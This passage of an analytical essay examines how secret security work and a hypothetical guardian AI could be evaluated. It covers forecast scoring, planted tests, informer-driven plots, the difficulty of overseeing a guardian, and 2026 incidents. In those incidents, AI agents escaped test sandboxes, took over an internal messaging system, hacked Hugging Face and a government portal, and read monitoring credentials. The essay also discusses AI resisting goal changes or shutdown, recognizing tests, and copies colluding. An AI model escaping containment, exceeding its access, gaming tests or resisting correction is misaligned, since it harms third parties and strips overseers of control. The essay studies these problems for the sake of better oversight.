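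That is a reasonable aim, because a minister also has only the words on the page. But it means the reports' poor score could come from vague writing as well as bad judgment. A report can't be called right or wrong if one reader takes it to mean a 20 percent chance and another takes it to mean 70 percent.

Neither method did well on these questions. By Mandel's figures, the average Brier score was 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the reports, and answering 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who gave each an 18 percent chance would have scored about 0.15, though nobody knew that rate in advance. The Canadian score of 0.074 is far better, but the questions were different and the Canadian analysts had supplied their own numbers, so the scores can't be used to compare the two countries' analysts.

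### The case for keeping score

Tetlock and Mellers argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that without such scores, agencies are caught in "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed American agencies after the attacks of September 2001 for failing to connect pieces of evidence, and after the invasion of Iraq for seeing connections that weren't there. An agency can satisfy its latest critics by changing how readily it issues warnings, without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones.

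The invented figures below show the difference for an agency that reviews 1,000 leads, 20 of which are real plots. The first two rows reflect the same level of skill under a standard statistical model of how people detect faint signals.

| Agency | Real plots flagged, out of 20 | Harmless leads flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| After criticism for false alarms | 10 | 20 |
| After criticism for a missed attack | 16 | 112 |
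| With better analysts | 16 | 20 |

A committee needs both columns to tell the agencies in the second and third rows apart, because they would seem to have improved equally if it looked only at missed plots.

Tetlock and Mellers wanted agencies to use accuracy scores to test their own methods. Managers, for example, rated analysts on how well they followed approved procedures, but nobody had checked whether the highest-rated analysts made the most accurate forecasts. All trainees also had to take courses in avoiding bias, without evidence that the courses made them more accurate. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) still found that agencies had adopted such methods without systematic testing. Most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy at all, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel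 and Irwin, 2021).

Agencies have reasons to avoid scoring their forecasts. The first one to publish its scores would reveal its mistakes while its rivals kept theirs hidden. Scoring might also show that cheaper methods do better. In their 2014 article, Tetlock and Mellers cite a *Washington Post* column reporting that methods from a $5 million-a-year forecasting tournament had beaten the intelligence agencies' own forecasts. Vague forecasts are safer, because the agency can claim to have been right whatever happens.

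An agency could publish its average score without revealing any forecast, avoiding much of the secrecy problem. But outsiders would have to trust its choice of questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that managers could raise their accuracy scores by adding easy questions or by reclassifying errors as "almost right". Suppose an analyst averages 0.20 on ten hard questions. If her manager adds 90 easy questions on which she averages 0.01, her overall score improves from 0.20 to 0.029, although her forecasting is no better. An overseer with a security clearance could prevent this by choosing the questions in advance.

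The Brier score also gives equal weight to a missed attack and a false alarm of the same size. An analyst who is wrong only once has an excellent score, even if her one miss was a world war. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that politicians could decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that agencies could then publish scores weighted accordingly. But politicians may not want to name a figure, because few would admit to tolerating any risk of missing a radioactive bomb. If they tolerated none, the agency would have to raise a great many false alarms.

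### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A sound warning gets a bad Brier score if the government acts on it in time, as in the earlier example of the analyst who foresaw an attack. Tetlock and Mellers call such warnings "self-negating". One of their examples is the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Few did, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there had been little danger. Similarly, Tetlock and Mellers argue that the September 2001 attacks would not have happened if an agency had obtained usable information about them.

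An analyst could avoid this by predicting what will happen if the government does nothing, but nobody can score that forecast once the government acts. The first Canadian study excluded all forecasts that depended on some other event, which were 15 percent of the judgments it collected.

A medical researcher can find out what a treatment prevents by leaving some randomly chosen patients untreated, but no government could ignore half its bomb warnings to see what happened.

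A weaker substitute is to check what happened with the leads a service did not follow, since security services usually have too few officers to follow them all. If hundreds of leads just below the cutoff turned out to be harmless, those just above it were probably not very dangerous either. This would help a service decide whether to hire more officers, but it reveals little about the most alarming leads, which the service always pursues.

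### Fake bombs at airports

Guards and screeners are easier to measure, because an inspector can run a planted test, staging a threat without telling them. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried fake explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The department then replaced the acting head of the screening agency.

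If the tests were independent, three catches in 70 imply a true detection rate between about 1 and 12 percent for threats of that kind, so bad luck can't explain the result. Planted tests also make it possible to compare screeners quickly. A tester could make 25 attempts in a week, while the committee in the earlier example needed about 25 calm years to tell an agency that fails 10 percent of the time from one that fails 20 percent.

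But the detection rate applies only to people who behave like the testers. Professional testers may know the equipment's weaknesses better than most terrorists do, in which case the rate for real terrorists would be higher. A terrorist group that had spent months studying one checkpoint might instead be caught less often than the testers.

The rate also doesn't show how many attacks the screeners stop, because that depends on how many people try. A checkpoint that catches 95 percent of fake bombs stops no attacks if nobody brings a real one, while a checkpoint that catches 5 percent stops one on average if 20 people do. Terrorists were not regularly blowing up American planes in 2015, so very few people can have been trying to carry bombs through those checkpoints. Few may have wanted to, or other agencies may have stopped those who did.

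Or they may have been afraid of being caught. A checkpoint can deter attackers who overestimate it, and publishing a detection rate of 4 percent could remove that deterrent. The screening agency therefore has a good reason to keep its results secret besides avoiding embarrassment, though an overseer with a security clearance could still see them.

### Guards who knew what was coming

Planted tests fail if the people being tested know about them, and researchers who test AI systems face the same problem. One example is a test of the guards at Y-12, a Tennessee plant where the Department of Energy stores enriched uranium and takes nuclear weapons apart. The plant staged the test on June 26, 2003, to get realistic data for its security plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

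Shortly before the test, two guards saw computer simulations of all four mock attacks, according to an inspector general's memo quoted in POGO's *Cheating on security tests at Y-12 is nothing new*. The Southeast Missourian's *Guards at nuclear weapons plant were warned of terror exercise* reports that the guards admitted this but denied preparing any differently. The inspector general still called the test "tainted and unreliable". He didn't have to prove that the guards had used the information, because the department could no longer tell how they would have done without it.

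Guards had also received such information in earlier tests, since the mid-1980s. *Guards cheated nuke security drills* (2004) describes how the guards learned which building and wall the mock attackers would choose, and whether there would be a diversion. Managers also replaced less prepared guards with their best ones. A high score may show what the best guards can do with a day's notice, which a real attacker wouldn't give them.

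In July 2012 a break-in by three protesters tested the plant's security. They cut through the fences and left spray paint and blood on the building that held the bomb-grade uranium. The guards took hours to respond, according to Security Magazine's *Report Blames DOE for Compromised Security Test at Y-12*. The department then ordered an inspection of the guard force, but the guards received copies of the inspection's written test in advance.

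The leaks extended beyond Y-12. The Center for Public Integrity reported that an official who also worked at another high-security site told investigators he had shared test materials in a similar way. A second article from the Center reported that examiners told the energy secretary's guards about tests in advance, drilled them on the answers, and automatically passed them on sections they didn't finish.

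In these cases, people who would benefit from a good result had access to the test. Having someone independent choose and pay the testers should help, as it did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. But a mock attack can't be a complete surprise. Guards at a nuclear site carry loaded guns, and somebody could get killed if nobody there knows about the exercise. The best an inspector can do is tell very few people and hide the exact time and method from the rest.

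Overseers could in principle use planted tests on spies as well as guards. They might send a case officer a fake informer with invented secrets and see whether the officer noticed. The CIA would have benefited from such a test in Cuba, where it spent years trusting informers who worked for Cuba. But false reports could mislead the government if they spread beyond the test, and officers who expected fakes might turn away real informers.

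### Counting foiled plots

Researchers can't test an agency by planting a terrorist plot without creating a real one, so they have counted real cases. In *The Plots That Failed* (2011), Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, examined 176 plots against American targets from a period of about 25 years, all of which were stopped or failed for another reason.

Dahl found that successful prevention usually depended on precise information about who was planning what. Inside the United States, that information came mostly from ordinary police work, including informers, undercover officers and tips from the public. Analysts seldom stopped a plot by piecing together scattered secret reports. Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on data that separated plots foiled by the authorities from plots that failed on their own and attacks that went ahead.

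These datasets are useful because they cover many cases, including ones that no agency chose to advertise. They suggest that a government that wants to stop more plots at home should consider its police and informers before buying another system for combining data. But the cases come from public sources, mainly news reports and court records. Prosecutors can present an informer to a jury, while intelligence agencies try to keep intercepted messages out of court, so a researcher may credit an informer with a case that began with an intercepted email.

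The datasets also miss plots that ended quietly. A service may deport a suspect, arrest him for fraud or let him know it is watching, and the outcome may not look like a foiled plot. For these reasons, the data are better evidence of how public cases ended than of how much each method contributes to safety.

### Plots that informers helped to create

Other errors make the count too high. In 2009 the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, who had placed fake bombs they believed were real outside synagogues in the Bronx. An FBI informer had supplied the bombs and offered the leader $250,000. The trial judge said that only the government could have made a terrorist out of the leader, but an appeals court upheld the convictions.

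Such cases are common enough to affect the totals. *Illusion of Justice* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, cites research that found almost 30 percent of federal terrorism convictions since 2001 came from operations in which an informer took an active part in the plot.

Defenders of these operations usually argue that a man who will plant a fake bomb might have planted a real one if he had met a different supplier. That is possible, and the FBI can't safely wait to find out. But how much danger the operation removed depends on how likely he was to meet such a supplier, which a jury doesn't have to decide in order to convict him.

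Suppose a service stops four plots that would certainly have gone ahead. Its informers also provide plans, money and fake bombs to ten people who, without that help, would each have had a 2 percent chance of attacking anyone. The service can truthfully report 14 foiled plots, but it has prevented only 4 + 10 × 0.02 = 4.2 attacks on average. If its informers do the same with twenty such people instead of ten, it can report 24 foiled plots but will have prevented only 4.4 attacks on average.

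The count also includes plotters who were in no position to succeed. In 2006 the FBI arrested seven men in Miami who had talked with informers about blowing up the Sears Tower in Chicago. They had no explosives, and an FBI official described their plans as more aspirational than operational. Arresting them may have been sensible, but their plot shouldn't count as much as one by a group with a working bomb.

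These cases also distort the share of plots that a service appears to catch. If it foils 90 plots and ten attacks go ahead, it seems to stop 90 percent. But if 60 of the foiled plots would have come to nothing anyway, it stopped 30 of the 40 that would otherwise have led to attacks, or 75 percent. A better dataset would record who first suggested the attack, who supplied the weapon, and whether the plotters could have got one without help. Researchers can often find these details in court records, though they would still have to estimate each plot's chance of success.

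### Which work can be measured

| Secret work | Most useful measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range analysis | Brier scores | Whether warnings were right when the government acted on them |
| Guarding and screening | Planted tests | How many real attackers would have tried |
| Judging informers | Planted informers, in principle | Whether officers would catch a better liar |
| Breaking up plots | Counts that record weapons and the role of informers | How many plots would have ended in attacks |
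| Covert action | None of the three | What the foreign country would have done otherwise |
| Deterrence | None of the three | Who gave up before starting |

The last column consists mostly of missing counterfactuals, which an agency cannot observe with any score, test or count. It could still make better guesses about them. For example, it could ask analysts with good Brier scores to read the file on each foiled plot and estimate the chance that the plot would have succeeded. Their record would be a good reason to prefer their estimates to those of the officers who broke up the plot. But the analysts would have earned that record on forecasts that could be compared with what happened, and nobody could ever check whether they were as accurate about foiled plots.

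## The argument that a guardian AI would repeat the problem at larger scale

Legislators can compare a security service with its foreign counterparts, replace its director and sometimes hear from its unhappy staff. A guardian AI that protected everyone might leave them none of these options. The first descriptions of something like it dealt mostly with the threat of dangerous technology, and much less with how anyone would tell whether the guardian was doing its job.

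### Goertzel's AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine that would protect people from their own inventions. He expected a "Singularity", in which machines far smarter than people transform the world in ways nobody can predict, and he wanted to delay it until people knew how to make it go well.

He argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that mass destruction keeps getting easier, and that people are becoming less able to spot dangerous projects in time. He also thought that a nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that was sure to stay friendly. In his sketch, the nanny:

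- is more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes;
- watches the world through surveillance systems and controls huge numbers of robots;
- prevents the development of any technology that would threaten its work;
- strongly resists changes to its own goals;
- avoids actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
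- hands control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The rule about majority opposition offers limited accountability because it depends on what people would think of an action if they knew about it. The nanny would have to estimate that itself, and nobody could check its estimate without learning about the action. Goertzel added a duty to listen when thoughtful people suggest that the nanny has misunderstood its goals, but he admitted that it might misunderstand this duty too and ignore them. He argued that the nanny only has to be better than the alternatives. But to judge whether it is, people would have to know how dangerous the world would be without it.

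A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever, which would remove the 200-year limit. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, Goertzel's main reason for building the nanny first no longer holds.

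### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would by default devastate the civilization that discovers it. One of his examples is a simple way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In today's population, that would be more than 8,000 people.

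Bostrom argues that surviving that discovery would take extremely reliable policing, and strong global government if some states refused to cooperate. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse.

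Bostrom doesn't say whether such a system would be a good idea overall. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure" and might drift away from the public interest more easily than national governments do.

Humans still make the decisions in this system, so it isn't fully a guardian AI, but the workload would push it toward becoming one. Suppose the programs wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the world's population every day. Officers would have to review about 8 million harmless people a day to find a few dangerous ones. If each review took an hour, this would require about a million officers working eight-hour shifts. A government that wanted to save money or react faster would be tempted to let the programs decide.

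### The argument in five premises

Neither Goertzel nor Bostrom examines in detail how people would judge a guardian's results. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument that they couldn't, but these proposals and the economics of secret agencies supply its parts:

1. A guardian produces catastrophes that do not happen, so its successes leave nothing for the public to see.
2. Catastrophes are rare, so a long calm is likely under a good guardian, a poor one or perhaps none at all.
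3. Only the guardian can read the evidence of the threats.
4. There is one guardian and one world, so people have nothing to compare it with.
5. People may be unable to replace the guardian, even if they come to think it is a bad one.

If all five hold, people could not tell a good guardian from a poor one, and could do little about a poor one even if they recognized it.

Goertzel's own analogy supports the claim about evidence. When critics asked how the nanny would notice somebody building a smarter rival, he told them to imagine a very intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison is reassuring about the nanny's ability, but it also implies that people could not review the nanny's work, just as chimps could not review a person's.

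Sagar's gatekeeper problem could also be worse for a guardian AI than for a government. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information does harm when it spreads. If the threat is a recipe for a plague that anyone could follow, the best evidence for the threat is the recipe. A sound guardian would have good reason to withhold the recipe even from cleared overseers, and a faulty guardian could give the same reason.

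Leaking would also be more dangerous. Bostrom mentions *The Progressive*, an American magazine that published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, partly because its writer thought official secrecy protected the people making the weapons. Even with the design, building a hydrogen bomb takes an industry. But if someone could build a leaked design in a kitchen, the leak that held the guardian to account could also cause the catastrophe the guardian was meant to prevent.

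### Two hundred calm years

Suppose a good guardian leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and a poor one leaves a 2 in 1,000 chance. People who start with even odds on which one they have would need about 2,990 years in a row without a catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is the good one, as with the rarest attacks in the earlier comparison of agencies.

Goertzel's nanny would run for at most 200 years. If those years passed without a catastrophe, the odds that it was the good guardian would rise only from even to about 1.2 to 1. Yet the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 18 percent under the good guardian and 33 percent under the poor one.

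When a security service misses an attack, the public learns from the failure and can replace the director, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Anyone who reads the guardian's record will therefore find no such catastrophe in it, however poor the guardian is. Some philosophers doubt that survivors can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence. If they are right, even 2,990 years without a catastrophe may not be enough to judge the guardian.

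It can be much easier to tell whether the guardian is better than nothing. The table compares a guardian that cuts the yearly risk to 1 in 1,000 with one that has no effect, again starting from even odds.

| Yearly risk without a guardian | Calm years to reach 20 to 1 that it works | Odds that it works after 200 calm years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | about 2,990 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | about 331 | 6 to 1 |
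| 1 in 10 | about 29 | over a billion to 1 |

The argument is therefore weakest in the kind of world Bostrom describes. If people had been blowing up a city every month before the guardian started work, a year without an attack would convince almost everyone that something had changed.

But to use the table, we would have to know the risk without a guardian, which is the missing counterfactual. A guardian that works well in a dangerous world and one that does nothing in a safe world would both have records of few or no disasters. If people installed a guardian before any disaster, as Goertzel hoped, they would never have measured the danger. Waiting for what Bostrom calls "warning shots" would give them a baseline, but only after a few cities had been destroyed, and the baseline would go out of date as technology changed.

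### Training takes the place of pay

Developers train AI systems instead of paying them as employers pay human agents. In training, they adjust the numbers inside a system until its behavior scores well on an objective they have chosen. A bonus for calm years would not affect a guardian's behavior unless its training had made it respond to money.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that the usual ways of controlling agents, which are incentives, monitoring and penalties, are all hard to apply to AI. Fines and prison don't deter a system that places no value on money or freedom. Developers could try to give it such values, but a system that valued its own wealth would have a conflict of interest with the people it served, and a system that valued its freedom might resist being turned off.

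Kolt also thinks these remedies often address the wrong problem. Human agents tend to cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do so through incompetence, especially in situations their training didn't cover. A guardian AI would face such situations in its most important cases, because many of the technologies it would have to stop don't exist yet.

Hidden results would still cause trouble, but earlier, during training. Developers can't score a system on the real catastrophes it has prevented, so they have to reward something they can see, such as catching simulated threats or writing convincing reports. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an officer who earns a bonus only for guard duty stops meeting informers. Similarly, rewarding convincing reports could produce a guardian that is better at reassuring people than at protecting them.

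Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover everything that might happen. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose using the theory of such contracts to understand alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. A guardian's objective would almost certainly be incomplete. For example, if it covered engineered diseases but left out the value of medical research, the guardian might score very well by closing every biology laboratory.

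LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI system has no values of its own, so its goals conflict with people's only because nobody can specify an objective completely. If so, writing better objectives would remove much of the conflict. But Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that AI agents can acquire goals that nobody gave them. Developers would also have to search a guardian AI for such goals if they are right.

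LaCroix adds that even a perfect objective isn't enough when people can't monitor or verify what the system does. This is consistent with Laffont and Martimort's finding that delegation causes no trouble when principal and agent share a goal, because their result requires the agent to pass on what it knows. A well-meaning guardian could still make a mistake, and its overseers would catch the mistake only if they could understand its evidence.

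Choosing the guardian well and finding its faults therefore matter more than rewarding it. Rauba and colleagues recommend screening AI agents for hidden traits and monitoring them for hidden actions. Their example of a useful bonus is one paid to a miner for a rich gold find, which the mine's owner can see. A guardian's principals can't see the catastrophes that didn't happen, so they would have to rely much more on screening and monitoring.

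Under American law, a principal can be liable for negligently choosing or supervising an agent who then harms someone, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025). The prospect of a lawsuit may make a company test its AI shopping assistant, but it would be a weak deterrent for whoever installs a guardian AI, because after the worst failure no one would be left to sue them.

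### Whether smarter agents are worse

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, doubts that more capable agents serve the people they act for worse. He was answering the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems would pursue what people can measure at the expense of what people care about. In a passage Hanson quotes, Christiano imagines law enforcement that reduces complaints and creates "a false sense of security". A guardian AI that reported calm year after year could create the same false sense of security.

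Hanson replied that economists have studied agents extensively and have not found that smarter ones cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the principal's losses tend to be modest. He thinks it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work.

Suppose an agent produces 100 units of value and the principal loses 20 of them because their interests differ. An agent twice as capable would produce 200, and the principal, losing value at the same rate, would lose 40 and keep 160 instead of 80. The principal would be worse off only if the loss exceeded 120, or 60 percent of the agent's output. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and suspects that the child would do better with capable ones.

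Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the economic literature is a poor guide to this question. They pointed out that its models seldom include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and that the results can change when the assumptions do. They also thought Hanson measured the damage too narrowly by focusing on agency rents, the extra gains an agent makes because the principal can't see everything. Those rents include what a minister gains by overcharging the young monarch, but the usual models don't cover a minister who takes the throne. They still thought economists could extend the models to estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might gain.

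The child's ministers also have rivals, and the kingdom may have judges. Hanson's example is reassuring partly because readers assume somebody could stop a bad minister.

Hanson lists conditions other than intelligence that make agents harder to manage, and several of them describe a guardian AI well. The argument about a guardian therefore doesn't depend on smarter agents being harder to manage.

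| Condition that makes agents harder to manage | Security service | Guardian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Principals and other agents can't see what the agent knows and does | Mostly true, though allied services see some of it | Depends on what access people build in |
| Results are a noisy sign of effort | True | True, and nobody may survive the clearest sign |
| The agent is unique | Partly true, since other countries have services | True |
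| Agents can easily coordinate | Sometimes true | Likely if it consists of many copies |
| The agent is impatient and dislikes risk | Often true | Depends on its training |

A less intelligent guardian would also be the only one of its kind, and its successes would be just as hard to see. It would probably miss more threats too. Hanson's point is therefore a good reason not to choose a less intelligent guardian, but it does little to show that people could judge a more intelligent one.

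### What a guardian could show its overseers

People could know some things about a guardian AI that they can never know about a human official. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. At MI5, Peter Wright could conduct an interview and never write it up. A guardian AI couldn't do this if all its messages and commands passed through a recorder it had no power to alter.

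A complete log would show what the guardian did, but might not show why. Rauba and colleagues point out that AI agents often explain a decision only after making it, and that the explanation may not match the computation that produced the decision.

Overseers could also replay the guardian's decisions. Reviewers of the American phone records program couldn't rerun an investigation without the records, but engineers could restore a copy of the guardian to its state before a decision, remove one piece of evidence and run it again. Suppose the guardian had ordered a raid after receiving an intercepted message. If copies without the message still ordered the raid in 950 of 1,000 replays, the message had little effect on the decision. Engineers could also change a suspect's nationality to see whether it had affected the decision.

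They would need many replays because, as Gabison and Xian note, agents built on language models can behave differently when given the same instructions twice. The replays would show only how the guardian's decision depended on its evidence, not what the suspect would have done without the raid.

Simulated threats are the AI version of a planted test, and they could save a lot of time. Overseers would again need about 2,990 successes in a row to tell a guardian that misses 1 in 1,000 simulated threats from one that misses 2 in 1,000, or nearly 10,000 trials on average if they allow for occasional failures. But these are trials instead of years, and a large computer might run them in a day.

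The test results would apply only to threats like the simulated ones. Designers can copy known diseases and weapons, but a real black ball may be something none of them has thought of. The guardian might also recognize the tests and behave differently during them, as guards can when someone warns them of an exercise.

Engineers can read every number inside an AI system, while inspectors have no comparable access to an official's mind. If engineers learned to interpret those numbers reliably, they might find a hidden goal before the guardian acted on it. That would help with adverse selection more directly than calm would. Rauba and colleagues warn that such interpretation is difficult in large systems and could become harder if future models do less of their reasoning in words.

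Finally, the guardian could show people a threat before removing it. Suppose it reports that someone is growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Independent scientists could visit and test a sample to confirm that the virus exists. They would also have to make sure that the guardian hadn't put it there, since a system that controlled robots and laboratories could create the threats it reported, much as FBI informers have supplied plotters with fake bombs.

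Some dangers would leave the guardian little time to show overseers the threat. In Bostrom's worst case, people have only hours or days between a discovery and a disaster. Overseers might let the guardian act first in emergencies and preserve the evidence for later review, as British judges do with urgent surveillance warrants. But a guardian that decides what counts as an emergency could use the exception too often.

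### No rivals and no whistleblowers

Somebody has to understand the evidence that all these methods produce. Kolt quotes legal scholars who see a basic difficulty in asking people to supervise systems that are supposed to outperform people. Overseers might understand the evidence about a virus in a freezer, but they could struggle to follow the guardian's case if it rested on faint patterns in billions of messages.

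Other AI systems could help monitor a guardian AI, which Kolt calls promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors can have the same faults as the system they monitor. Suppose one system finds 90 threats, another finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. If the systems work independently, the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations gives a total of about 100 threats, only two of which are on neither list. But if the second system is a copy of the first, the lists will be nearly identical, and the method will give a total close to the number already found, even if both systems missed half the threats. Developers would have to train the monitors separately, preferably on different data and with different methods.

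A rival with real power could be a better check on a guardian AI, but Goertzel's design seems to rule this out, because the guardian he proposes would stop any technology that threatened its work. Two powerful guardians might also fight each other or cooperate against their overseers.

Staff have often revealed what secret agencies were doing. Employees exposed the Commerce Department's investigators, and a contractor disclosed the NSA's phone records program. Bostrom's monitoring stations would have many thousands of employees, any of whom might object to an order, but a guardian that ran on copies of one program would have no employees to object. Developers could train some copies to report misconduct by the others, but a fault in the training might affect every copy.

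Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", a safeguard that doesn't depend on the system's staff. A surveillance system would operate only with the permission of several independent parties, each seeing only the information it needed. This would make it harder for one person or group to misuse the system. But it could leave each party with too little information to judge the whole system, as happened with the congressional committees whose members couldn't discuss secret programs with each other.

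Even overseers who discovered a serious fault might be unable to correct it. Kolt notes that turning off an AI agent can be very disruptive if people depend on it, and that some agents may be able to resist. A government that dismisses an agency head still has the agency, but people who turned off a guardian could be unprotected until its replacement was ready, so they might reasonably keep one they knew to be mediocre. They could reduce this danger by keeping a second, independently trained guardian on standby, but they would need to arrange that before giving the first one much power.

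### Which remedies reach the missing counterfactual

| Remedy | What it could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | What the guardian did | Whether it made a difference |
| Replayed decisions | What the guardian would have done with other evidence | What its targets would have done |
| Simulated threats | How often it catches threats of that kind | How many real threats there are |
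| Inspection of its workings | Some hidden goals and faults | How dangerous the world is without it |
| Threats shown before removal | That the danger was real | Whether it would have led to a catastrophe |
| Separately trained monitors | Some of the threats it missed | What those threats would have led to |
| Random inaction on minor threats | How many of them would have done harm | Whether the same is true of major threats |

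Most of these remedies would reveal hidden actions, hidden results or faults in the guardian itself. Only random inaction would measure what happens when the guardian does not act.

Suppose a guardian finds 1,000 minor online frauds in progress and predicts that 30 percent would cause serious losses if left alone. Its overseers make it ignore 100 of them, chosen at random, and they compensate the victims. If about 30 cause serious losses, the prediction was accurate, and the guardian prevented about 270 serious frauds by stopping the other 900. If only three do, it prevented about 27, and its prediction overstated its value tenfold.

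Nobody could run this trial on plagues or nuclear bombs. A guardian with a good record on fraud would deserve somewhat more trust when it estimated larger dangers, but that record may be little evidence that it can predict plagues designed to kill billions, which are far less common than fraud. The record would be an especially weak guide to its judgments of people who have not yet acted. Bostrom imagines frightened governments locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of destroying a city. The public would see people in prison and no disaster whether or not the guardian's estimates were right, just as it does when a security service reports foiled plots.

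For some natural threats, people could work out what would have happened without the guardian. If a guardian reported an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, astronomers could measure its path, calculate where it would land and agree on the answer before the guardian pushed it aside. Nobody would seriously doubt that it would have hit. But no comparable calculation exists for what a person with a dangerous recipe would have decided to do, and Goertzel and Bostrom wanted protection mainly from people.

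## What present AI systems show about unseen work

No existing AI system has the job of protecting humanity, and people can still compare rival systems and switch off one they distrust. The events of 2026 therefore can't test the whole argument about a guardian AI. They bear mainly on the premise that only the guardian could read the evidence, and on how well remedies such as complete logs and simulated threats work in practice.

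### How long developers took to notice

AI companies increasingly run their models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. It had meant to seal the tests off from the internet, but agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the main events as follows:

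- From May 12, agents in training left each other messages in a shared internal system that OpenAI had not set up for that purpose.
- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using these messages, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced it to a test in which agents were exchanging messages, and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
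- On July 5, after the shared system had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7.
- From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network. The next day it concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted the company that day to ask about it. OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. That was 23 days after the alarm and about 55 days after the internal team's observation.

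The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool OpenAI used to watch for intrusions.

Other incidents took longer to come out. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic's models also left test environments and got into outside organizations' systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website.

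| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September, when OpenAI told the government |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organizations | From April | By late July | July 30, from Anthropic |

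Some of this delay came before the developer understood what its agents had done, when it was itself a principal who couldn't see the work. In the Australian case, the developer took longer still to tell the government, and during that time it was the one keeping a result hidden.

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was monitoring its own servers. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, it was the fire alarm for a problem that OpenAI had seen through its own patrols and misjudged. An AI system that did harm without an alert victim might go undetected for much longer.

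Judging fairly the decision to let the test continue in June would require knowing how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response, but it says so with hindsight, which makes it easy to judge the staff too harshly.

### Keeping records and reading them

The agents' commands and written reasoning were recorded throughout. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much work it took to use those records. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

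The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens, which are the fragments of text that language models process. If the average transcript had 3 million tokens, at about three quarters of a word per token, the set would contain about 2.9 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need almost a century to finish.

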